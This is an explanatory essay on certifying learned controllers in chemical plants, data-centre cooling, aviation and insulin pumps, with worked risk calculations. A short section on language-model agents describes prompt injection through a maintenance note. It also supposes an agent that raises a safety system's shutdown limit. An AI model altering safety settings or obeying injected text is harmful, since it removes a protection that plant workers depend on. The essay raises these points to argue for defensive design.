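Chemical plants and refineries already separate the equipment that runs a process from the equipment that stops it in an emergency, so they are a natural place to try runtime assurance with a learned controller. AI now sets valves at a synthetic rubber plant in Japan and controls part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The standard for process plants allows this, largely because it requires so little of the ordinary control system. But if the AI causes more upsets than the controller it replaces, the plant needs better protection.

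### Why the safety system has its own sensors and valves

IEC 61511 is the process industry's version of IEC 61508. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), contains the requirements for safety instrumented systems, which shut down part of a plant when a measurement passes a limit. A learned controller would be part of the ordinary control system, and the safety instrumented system normally has its own separate sensors, computer and valves.

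Suppose the controller and the safety system read the same pressure sensor, and it sticks at 5 bar. The controller keeps letting gas in, and the safety system doesn't stop it because it also reads 5 bar. The 61508 Association (2017) lists common-cause and systematic failures among its reasons for separating the two systems. It wrote this to help companies that buy combined control and safety systems judge whether enough separation remains.

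Engineers are not supposed to rely heavily on the ordinary control system. According to *Process control systems*, guidance copied to a forum for instrumentation engineers, analysts should treat its failure as a possible start of an accident and, as under IEC 61508, assume it fails at least once in about 11 years. If they count on it to respond to a problem, they should assume it fails at least one time in ten. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, likewise says in its podcast on IEC 61511 that engineers may count on the control system to reduce a risk by a factor of 10 at most. If the control system measures out chemicals that react violently in the wrong proportions, other equipment has to guard against that error.

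These limits also apply to conventional controllers, even those that have worked well for decades. Being hard to assess therefore puts a learned controller at little disadvantage here.

### How much protection an AI controller needs

To work out how reliable the safety system must be, engineers often use layer of protection analysis, which the IEC describes in an annex to the third part of IEC 61511. They estimate how often something starts the accident and multiply this by the probability that each layer of protection fails. For a pressurised tank with a relief valve, a spring-loaded valve that lets gas out when the pressure is too high, the formula is

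ruptures per year = upsets per year × P(relief valve fails) × P(safety system fails)

Suppose the ordinary control system lets the pressure rise too far once every 10 years, the relief valve fails 1 time in 100, and the company tolerates one rupture in 100,000 years. The safety system may then fail at most 1 time in 100. If a learned controller lets the pressure rise too far once a year instead, the safety system may fail at most 1 time in 1,000. These figures are invented, though once every 10 years is close to the lowest rate that analysts may assume for any ordinary control system.

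| | Conventional controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Tolerable ruptures per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Safety system may fail at most | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Level required | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

The standard therefore permits the learned controller, but the company has to pay for a safety system that fails a tenth as often.

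Most companies would look for an alternative because, according to Kenexis, designers never want to build a safety function to SIL 3 if they can combine several separate layers instead. They could add a simple cut-off to the control system that closes the inlet valve at 7.5 bar, whatever the AI commands. With the maximum credit, the cut-off is assumed to stop nine upsets in ten, so the safety system is again allowed to fail 1 time in 100. The cut-off has to work independently of the AI. Kenexis adds that IEC 61511 limits the control system to two items in one accident scenario, and the AI's upset and the cut-off would probably be those two. A standby controller that takes over when the first one breaks doesn't count as redundancy, since it would typically run the same program.

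The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose one in twenty of the conventional controller's upsets comes from a stuck sensor that the safety system also uses. Such upsets would occur 0.005 times a year, and only the relief valve could then prevent a rupture. Ruptures from this cause alone would average one in 20,000 years, five times the tolerable rate.

The result also depends on knowing how often the AI causes an upset. By the rule for failure-free tests, the company would need three years without an upset to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one a year, and 30 years to show that it is below 0.1 a year. A cautious company would start with a pessimistic figure and install the extra protection first.

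If the AI causes more than one upset a year, engineers can no longer use this calculation. It relies on the probability of failure on demand, which depends on how long a fault can stay hidden between tests. At one upset a month, the calculation would require a safety system that fails no more than 1 time in 12,000, which is SIL 4, even though the next upset would soon reveal a fault. Engineers therefore look at how often the safety system breaks. If staff repair it after the first upset it misses, and the relief valve handles 99 in 100 of the missed upsets, the safety system must break no more than once in 1,000 years, or about 10⁻⁷ times an hour.

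This rate is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. It is a stricter requirement than the one for yearly upsets, so a worse controller is not held to a looser standard. A system that is tested once a year and fails 1 time in 1,000 demands breaks about once in 500 years. Frequent upsets also interrupt production and may wear out the shutdown valve.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Operators at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. The operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and sudden weather changes could disturb both. Plant staff had tried and failed to automate the job with conventional methods.

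The control systems maker Yokogawa (2022) reports how it and the plant's owner (then JSR, now ENEOS Materials) gave this job to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They began in August 2020 by building a simulator of the plant, where the AI could practise without operating the real column. Engineers then compared its decisions with past records, including its responses when something had gone wrong. They also tried it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

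At an ENEOS chemical plant, operators spent six months typing the AI's recommendations into the control system themselves when they agreed with them. The AI then set the two valves directly from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days nobody had to take over, and the column made no substandard product. This account comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article about a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS.

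The plant kept its existing alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold). Engineers also put rule-based limits on the AI's commands, and operators could switch the AI off and return to normal control. Sakura said the AI "was never the only safety barrier".

The operators did not trust the AI at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They are now comfortable with it, and their colleagues see the unusual moves as a source of new know-how.

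Layer of protection analysis covers only the accident scenarios that engineers have listed, usually with familiar causes in mind, such as a stuck valve or operator error. An AI controller that combines valve movements in new ways could cause an upset that is not on the list and that the relief valve may be too small to handle. Limits on the AI's commands reduce this risk because engineers can check the worst combination the limits allow.

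After maintenance, the test continued for the rest of the year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. According to Yokogawa (2023), the column used 40 percent less steam than under manual control, and ENEOS formally adopted the AI in March 2023. By the time of Sakura's talk, the AI had run for more than four years, and he attributed no problems to the model.

This is the best evidence so far that a learned controller can operate valves in a chemical plant for years, though all of it comes from the company that sells the system and a satisfied customer. The 40 percent refers to the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level in this column, not to the plant's total steam use. The hazard also seems modest. Yokogawa describes the consequences of poor control as impure butadiene and wasted steam, but doesn't discuss whether the two valves could cause a fire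 or an explosion.

Four years without an upset would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the upset rate is below about 0.75 a year. That is a good result, but it does not yet support the rate of 0.1 a year in the tank example. The calculation also assumes that the same model ran for all four years. Yokogawa wrote in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified, but its later account describes a new version that started up in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

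The project fits Pinker's picture of engineers who test before they hand over control. A Japanese government programme for industrial safety subsidised it, and managers from Yokogawa and the plant had previously served on a committee that wrote guidelines for judging the reliability of AI in plant safety.

### Google's cooling systems

A data centre's cooling plant consists largely of pumps, fans and water chillers. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings for Google's data centres. By August 2018 the AI was applying the settings itself at several sites, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

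Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software rejects combinations whose predicted effects are too uncertain or that break the operators' safety rules, then chooses the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. Before the data centre applies these settings, its local control system also checks them against its own limits. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, control returns automatically to conventional rules, and operators can switch the AI off at any time.

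Google's operators had asked for this change because they found carrying out the recommendations by hand too much work. Hendrycks predicts that companies will drop human checks for reasons like this. Google did drop human approval of individual actions, but it added automatic checks instead and left operators in charge of the limits.

Google gave up some possible savings when it let AI control data center cooling directly. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the AI's recommendations had saved around 40 percent of cooling energy. For direct control, Gamble and Gao deliberately kept the AI within a narrower range of settings. Savings started at 12 percent and reached about 30 percent after nine months. They planned to widen the range later, which would require new evidence of safety.

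The savings are uncertain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 40 percent claim because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system in more detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane used AI to control the chillers of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the chillers on alternate days. Under the AI, the chillers used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

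Every five minutes this system considers 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Several networks predict what each combination would do to the measurements that have to stay within limits, such as a water temperature. The software keeps a combination only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is how much they disagree, α is a constant that sets the degree of caution, and u is the limit. Suppose the water must not get warmer than 8°C, α is 1, and the average prediction is 7.5°C. If σ is 0.4°C, the combination passes, because the sum is 7.9. If σ is 0.6°C, the sum is 8.1 and the software rejects it.

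This works well when the networks disagree in unfamiliar conditions, but networks trained on the same data may agree on a wrong answer. Although the buildings could tolerate small violations of the measurement limits, Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that the measurements would stay within them. Each building's own control system therefore checks every action and can change it. If the AI finds no safe action, it returns control to the conventional rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes.

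The AI also retrains every day on the latest data, and it sometimes tries a setting it is less sure about so that it can learn more. This may be reasonable when a mistake makes an office too warm, but it would be hard to justify for the pressurised tank, where TR 5469 allows learning only during development.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google may only have combined a learned prediction with a search for the best settings. Luo and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, call their algorithm reinforcement learning and say it resembles Google's data-centre system. The label matters little for safety, because the settings depend on a neural network's predictions either way.

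### Deployments since 2025

The most ambitious recent example is the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several cooperating AI controllers, based on the algorithm from Yokkaichi, were running the plant's acid gas removal. This process uses chemicals called amines to strip unwanted gases from natural gas. These gases typically include hydrogen sulphide, which can kill in small concentrations, so a serious failure could be much worse than a batch of impure butadiene.

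The companies again trained the AI in a simulator and extended its control in three phases. They connected it to the plant's existing control system to use that system's safety functions. Early results included 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, about 5 percent less electricity, and far fewer operator interventions. Evaluation was still under way, and Yokogawa did not publish how often the AI had triggered a safety function, a figure that would matter more in a layer of protection analysis than the reduction in steam.

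Data centre operators are also experimenting with AI, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites only one recent result from a production site, energy savings of 14 to 21 percent. The AI at that site learned from existing records, so it did not have to try risky settings on live equipment. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says the use of deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, is still in its early stages in full-scale data centres. It cites an experiment in a tropical facility that saved only 3 percent at full load and 5.5 percent at part load.

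Researchers have also compared ways of keeping the temperature within limits. One is to penalise violations in the reward to teach the AI to avoid them. In another, the AI first learns to imitate the existing controller, and separate software then corrects its unsafe commands. The second approach led to far fewer violations in work that *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews. This result supports the case for a separate check.

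Developers now often plan the handover in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulated test for controllers of liquid cooling, outlines a plan to move from simulation to a small physical test rig, and then to a "shadow mode" in a real data centre. There, the AI will receive live readings and calculate commands, but the software will only record them and compare them with the existing controller's actions. This adds no risk, but Ladkin's objection about feedback applies, because shadow mode can't show how the plant would have responded to the AI's commands.

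### Language models and plant controllers

In December 2025, nine security agencies from the United States and six allied countries issued advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, they write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their main reason is that these models can invent plausible but false information, which could mislead an operator or a machine. They add that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input may produce different answers.

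The agencies sort uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment, from sensors and valves at level 0 to a company's business network at levels 4 and 5. They expect predictive machine-learning models at levels 0 to 3. They say language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data sent out from the plant. None of the deployments at Yokkaichi, Fadhili or Google's data centres uses a language model to choose settings.

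For AI in general, CISA and its partners advise plant owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also recommend a way to return to conventional or manual control, and thresholds that trigger the return. The Yokkaichi plant fits most of this advice. Operators watch the AI and can switch it off, but they do not approve each valve movement, so the plant relies on its limits and interlocks to act in time. The advice is voluntary, and the word "limit" gives plant owners wide discretion.

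A language model could affect when a valve opens without sending it a command, by drafting a new controller program that an engineer then approves. The agencies expect suppliers to sell more devices with built-in AI that can help engineers set up and modify controls. For AI that updates control programs, the agencies recommend safety thresholds and points at which a person has to intervene.

A language-model agent, which can carry out a series of actions on its own, would add risks if it could write to controllers directly. Attackers can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent reads, such as a maintenance note. Even without an attacker, an agent with broad access to the plant's network might change the safety system's settings as well as the valve's position.

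Suppose such an agent runs the pressurised tank and causes one upset a year. Suppose also that in one upset out of a hundred, the same mistaken reasoning leads it to raise the shutdown limit beyond what the tank can withstand. Only the relief valve can then prevent a rupture, and ruptures from this cause alone would average one in 10,000 years, ten times the tolerable rate. A more reliable shutdown valve would not help, because the safety system would not close it until the pressure was already too high for the tank. The plant would have to prevent the agent from changing the limit, for example by keeping the safety system off every network the agent can reach.

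## Why is it hard to certify a learned flight controller?

A chemical plant can let AI set its valves because a separate system can shut the process down. That isn't possible for an aircraft in flight, and a controller that sends the wrong commands to the elevators or rudder may crash it within seconds. Aviation authorities therefore want evidence about the controller itself, including a record of which written requirement each piece of its software fulfils. Nobody can produce that record for a neural network's parameters. No general rule bans learned flight controllers, but as of late 2026 no civil authority appears to have certified one that moves the control surfaces of a passenger aircraft.

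### From the severity of a failure to the rigour of the work

Engineers classify each failure of an aircraft's systems by the worst harm it could cause, and the authorities' guidance sets a maximum probability for each class. These are the figures for large passenger aeroplanes. The last column gives the number of objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

| Worst effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Design assurance level | Software objectives |
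|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

Regulators derived the limit for catastrophic failures from accident records. At the time, airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. New designs were to do no worse, so all such faults together could cause at most one accident per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which limits each to one per billion hours.

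Engineers calculate failure rates for hardware but not for software, as under IEC 61508. Instead, they assign software a design assurance level, which determines how much work its developers have to do and document. Testing alone can't replace this work, since demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

The requirements are lower where fewer people are at risk. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in July 2024, suggests that Level D may be enough for a small drone, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

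### What DO-178C asks of Level A software

Suppose an airliner's software raises the spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing. It may raise them only if the wheels are turning, the landing gear is carrying the aircraft's weight and the thrust levers are at idle. Raising the spoilers fully just after take-off could be catastrophic, so this software is Level A.

The developers start with a requirement for the whole aircraft, for example that the spoilers must never rise fully during take-off. From this they derive requirements for the spoiler system, then for its software, then for individual routines, before writing any code. They record the links between these steps, so a reviewer can trace any line of code back to the requirement behind it, and any requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it.

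The developers base their tests on the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, which takes two tests for the spoilers. At Level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. This takes four tests, one with all the conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. If the tests don't run some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something that nobody asked for.

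Level A also requires more independent checking. For 30 of its 71 objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must verify it.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

If the company trains a network to decide when to raise the spoilers, its engineers can still write the requirements for the aircraft and the spoiler system. They can also write ordinary code that carries out the network's arithmetic, and show that it does so correctly. They can trace that code to the trained network, but they can't trace the network to the requirements, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37 instead of 0.38. The FAA describes a large network as thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic "that cannot be traced to higher level requirements".

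Code coverage, the share of the code that tests exercise, is as uninformative here as under IEC 61508, because a single test can exercise a whole network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), written by employees of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describes another problem. Companies train networks on powerful computers and then run them on small ones in the aircraft, which can introduce subtle differences.

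Regulators want to fill the gap by examining how the network learned, an approach the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learning assurance. Developers show that their data cover the conditions of use, test the network on separate data, and document how they produced each version. EASA's guidance also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform on new data. Such limits generally assume that the new data resemble the old, so they offer little protection against distribution shift.

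Even a very accurate network may fall far short of aviation's safety targets. Suppose a network looks for the runway in ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one wrong answer is enough to cause a major failure. To keep such failures below one in 100,000 hours, the network may be wrong at most once in 3.6 billion pictures. Demonstrating this would take about 11 billion independent test pictures without a mistake. Designers can make the target easier to meet by comparing the network's answers with other sensors or by ignoring a single odd answer, although a shadow that causes an error in one picture will probably cause one in the next.

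### What the authorities accept so far

The scheme that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators classifies AI by its autonomy. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts under a person's oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. These numbered levels are separate from the letters A to E.

EASA's guidance from March 2024 covers autonomy Levels 1 and 2. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will initially accept a network only if developers trained it before use by supervised learning, meaning from labelled examples, and it is not part of Level A or B equipment. In June 2026 EASA proposed a new version, open for comments until 12 August, that also explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

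Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, aimed at AI that assists or works with people. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) gives the end of 2027 as the date for this rulemaking. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

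The FAA starts with individual projects and plans to generalise from them. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose a Level D function, and the pilot can ignore the advice. They recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle how a novel design can comply with existing rules.

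The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for learned AI in highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years. It regards learning AI as a research topic and a lower priority, since nobody can approve each version of a system that keeps changing.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, is preparing a common method, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes a first edition limited to supervised learning and Level C, so developers can't use it if their hazard assessment requires Level A or B. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*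 page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and an analysis of reinforcement learning due in June 2027.

| | Criticality | Learning | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Initially not Level A or B | Supervised, completed before use; draft guidance also covers reinforcement learning | First rulemaking proposal published, second stage to come |
| FAA | Low levels first, such as D | Completed before use | Agreements for individual projects |
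| ARP6983/ED-324 | Up to Level C | Supervised, completed before use | Draft |

These limits exclude a learned controller for an airliner's elevators because it would be Level A. A small drone's controller could meet the criticality limit, but developers often train flight controllers by reinforcement learning, which the first edition of the joint standard does not cover. A developer might avoid this problem by training a network to copy an existing controller, which counts as supervised learning.

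The authorities also disagree about what the evidence should be. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the joint standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants measurements of the network, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly. The FAA seems to have the better argument, because the experience linking careful methods to rare failures comes from conventional software. But measurements alone face the problem of the 11 billion pictures, so developers will probably need both measurements and careful methods.

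Certification is slow. The Swiss start-up Daedalean, for example, planned to get Level C certification in 2023 for a network that spots other aircraft, and Level B in 2024 for an emergency landing system that directly controls the aircraft. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reports that the network for spotting aircraft was still awaiting approval, which the company hoped to have by early 2025.

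### Whether a backup could lower the bar

Engineers could pair the network with a verified monitor and backup, following ASTM F3269. Aviation's system development guidelines already let designers assign a lower assurance level to one part if an independent part covers its failures. However, EASA won't lower a network's level just because the network is part of a larger system, so designers would have to prove that the monitor and backup work.

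The FAA wants research on why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the main system in such designs. The warehouse robot's brakes can't be its main system because they keep it safe but can't make deliveries. An aircraft's backup, however, has to keep the aircraft flying and eventually land it. A company that has certified such a backup at Level A already has a working flight controller, so it must explain what the network adds. The network might save fuel or cope better with damage, but those benefits would have to justify the extra cost.

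### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

Machine learning already has some influence on collision avoidance. The FAA says the designers of ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of other aircraft, replaced hand-written scenarios with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. The designers calculated large tables of scores in advance, so no neural network has to run in the aircraft.

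The table for ACAS Xu, the drone version, scores each of five recommendations (no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right) for many combinations of distance, angle and speed. An early version of the table took up over two gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes.

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and their colleagues at Stanford wrote a program called Reluplex to prove facts about these networks. One is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within a specified range of distances and speeds, the network always recommends some action.

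Each network has 300 neurons, each of which either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons do which, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check quickly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so the program has to rule out almost all of them without checking each one. Some proofs took many hours, and a few attempts ran out of time. Newer programs are much faster and can handle far larger networks, at least for narrow properties. Networks that interpret pictures lack a complete specification, and these programs can't supply one.

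The proofs also covered single recommendations, while a collision results from a series of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters in which the early ACAS Xu networks guided a drone. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every recommendation instantly and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. Even with these favourable assumptions, they found encounters that end in a collision. Ladkin's objection about feedback therefore applies to proofs as well as tests. Bak and Tran's result concerns the prototype networks, not the tables, but researchers had been studying those networks for five years by then.

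### Learned controllers in test aircraft

Engineers have given learned controllers much more authority in experimental aircraft. The neural network in NASA's modified F-15 kept adapting in flight, which makes it learning AI in the FAA's terms. According to Ladkin, it was supposed to help the pilot fly a damaged aircraft and to allow manoeuvres that standard controls could not achieve. NASA flew it with a pilot on board over a sparsely populated part of the Mojave Desert. Before flight, engineers checked such networks by Monte Carlo simulation, running many simulated flights under randomly chosen conditions.

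The network was meant to make a damaged aircraft easier to fly, but the results were mixed. In one series of flights, NASA simulated a jammed tail surface and asked pilots to fly in formation with and without the network. Its engineers reported in 2007 that the network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. But it also made roll harder to control, and pilots tended to overcorrect, rocking the aircraft from side to side.

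The US Air Force's X-62A is an F-16 rebuilt to imitate other aircraft. Machine-learning agents first flew it in December 2022, and in 2023 they fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the programme with the Air Force, did not say who won. It said that safety pilots on board could switch the agents off but never needed to during the dogfights.

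This shows that learned controllers can fly a fighter through violent manoeuvres, but it offers little evidence about rare failures. DARPA counted 21 test flights. If each had lasted two hours without a failure, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that failures occur less than about once every 14 flight hours. The teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same controller.

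In both aircraft, safety depended on a trained pilot who expected trouble and could take over. Airline pilots could not stay this ready for hours on every flight. The experiments fit the FAA's plan to gain experience where few people are at risk, but they differ from Pinker's description of engineers who keep unproven machines away from the controls.

### Does strict certification save lives or cost them?

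Airliners are already so safe that a new controller could do little to improve their safety and could easily reduce it. Conventional software developed to Level A rarely causes accidents, though the Boeing 737 MAX showed that certification can fail. It therefore seems sensible to keep a neural network out of an airliner's flight controls until its developers can show that it is at least as reliable as conventional software.

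Still, automation has prevented many accidents, and some useful functions may need machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention finding casualties in difficult conditions and detecting unexpected obstacles from a helicopter. They warn that if Europe and the United States demand different evidence, the cost of certifying everything twice would probably keep companies from using the technology. All three work for companies that would benefit from easier certification, but the concern is reasonable.

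The difficulty of certifying learned controllers limits automation less than it first appears, because much automation doesn't need to learn. *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024), an article that favours machine learning, says older technologies can already provide most of the functions needed for fully autonomous flight. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which saved an unconscious pilot, doesn't use a neural network. In 2020 the FAA approved a Garmin system that can land a small aircraft if its pilot collapses, and it too uses conventional software.

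The case for learned systems is strongest in small private aircraft. In the United States these have about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure in an airliner. A hypothetical network that prevented a tenth of those accidents and caused one of its own every 10 million hours would prevent ten accidents for each one it caused, but would still miss the airliner target by a factor of 100. Applying the airliner standard to every aircraft would exclude such a network, and more people would die as a result.

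The FAA does, however, match its demands to the risk, and EASA says that the evidence should be proportionate. The AIA, the American aerospace industry's association, also wants regulators to begin with low-risk uses and systems that improve safety. Slow procedures may be a bigger obstacle than the targets themselves. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving issue papers, the route Collins used. The bill's text also asks the agency to work out how far each project can rely on industry standards, but leaves that decision to the head of the FAA. Such a law could speed up decisions about neural networks without lowering the standard of evidence, if the FAA has enough specialists to judge that evidence.

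## How does an AI-driven medical device get approval to act on a patient?

Medical regulators weigh a device's risks against its benefits, so they can approve a machine that sometimes injures people if patients would do worse without it. A learned flight controller, by contrast, has to meet failure limits that regulators set in advance. Since 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised several systems that automatically give insulin to people with diabetes. These systems mostly use conventional control, and most of the AI devices the agency has authorised only give information to a clinician.

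### Three standards for an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can make the user unconscious or kill them, and too little insulin for many hours lets acids build up in the blood, which can also be fatal.

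The pump maker's engineers start with ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. As under IEC 61508, they list the hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them, by safer design where possible. ISO 14971 has no table of failure rates, and the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk exceeds those criteria and the engineers can't practicably reduce it further, the company may argue that the device's medical benefit outweighs the risk. The company must keep collecting information about the device after it goes on sale.

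IEC 62304 covers the software. Engineers assume the software will fail and classify it by the worst harm the failure could cause. Class A software can't injure anyone, Class B could cause a minor injury, and Class C could cause serious injury or death. An insulin controller is normally Class C, unless something outside the software, such as a separate circuit that limits the dose, makes serious harm unlikely enough. Class C developers must document the detailed design of every software unit. As with aircraft software, they can do this for the code that runs a neural network, but the documentation won't explain the network's parameters.

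The third standard, IEC 60601-1-10, is for devices that measure a patient and adjust the treatment. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that companies follow this standard or an equivalent method. The patient is part of the control loop, so engineers have to describe how patients respond to the treatment, how long the response takes, and how much it varies between patients and from day to day. They also list disturbances, such as meals or another drug, and show that the controller can handle them.

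Some hazards are specific to medicine. A device that keeps a patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug may prevent the alarm from sounding while the patient gets worse. The FDA therefore recommends that the device display current and past doses and warn staff if it has been running at its maximum rate for longer than expected.

The guidance contains little about machine learning. The FDA asks companies to discuss learned controllers with it individually, and to describe the model, its training, and how well the patients in the data represent the intended users. This case-by-case approach gives the agency more freedom than aviation regulators have, but companies can't look up in advance how much evidence they will need.

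### Dose limits and fallback modes

Insulin from a pump takes an hour or more to have most of its effect, so a controller that used only the latest glucose reading would be dangerous. Suppose the reading is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50. The controller gives two units. Five minutes later the reading is still 220, so it gives two more. After an hour it has given 24 units, enough in theory to lower glucose by 1,200 mg/dL.

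A safer rule subtracts the insulin that hasn't acted yet:

dose = (glucose − target) / drop per unit − insulin still active

Now the second dose is zero. The FDA recommends that designers consider limits of this kind, as well as limits on dose size and on how quickly the rate may change.

The user needs some insulin all the time, so "off" isn't a safe state for the pump. If the sensor stops working, the software can enter a fallback mode and deliver insulin at a preset rate. The device has to tell the user what happened and how much insulin it has already given. Designers also have to allow for the time the user takes to respond, which may be hours if the user is asleep.

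These protections are a form of runtime assurance and would also work with a learned controller. But a maximum dose high enough for a large meal could be lethal for someone who hasn't eaten, and the glucose sensor can't immediately detect a meal. Partly for this reason, users still enter information about their meals. According to *Fully closed-loop systems*, every commercial system needs at least a rough description of the user's carbohydrates for the best results.

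### How many AI devices act on a patient?

*Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, a review of machines that give patients fluids, distinguishes three arrangements. In decision support, the software calculates a change and a clinician carries it out. In a provider-in-the-loop system, the machine carries out the change after a clinician approves it. A fully closed-loop system makes the change without approval. Engineers can turn the first arrangement into the third by connecting a pump, or the second into the third by removing the approval step, so a small technical change can greatly increase the risk.

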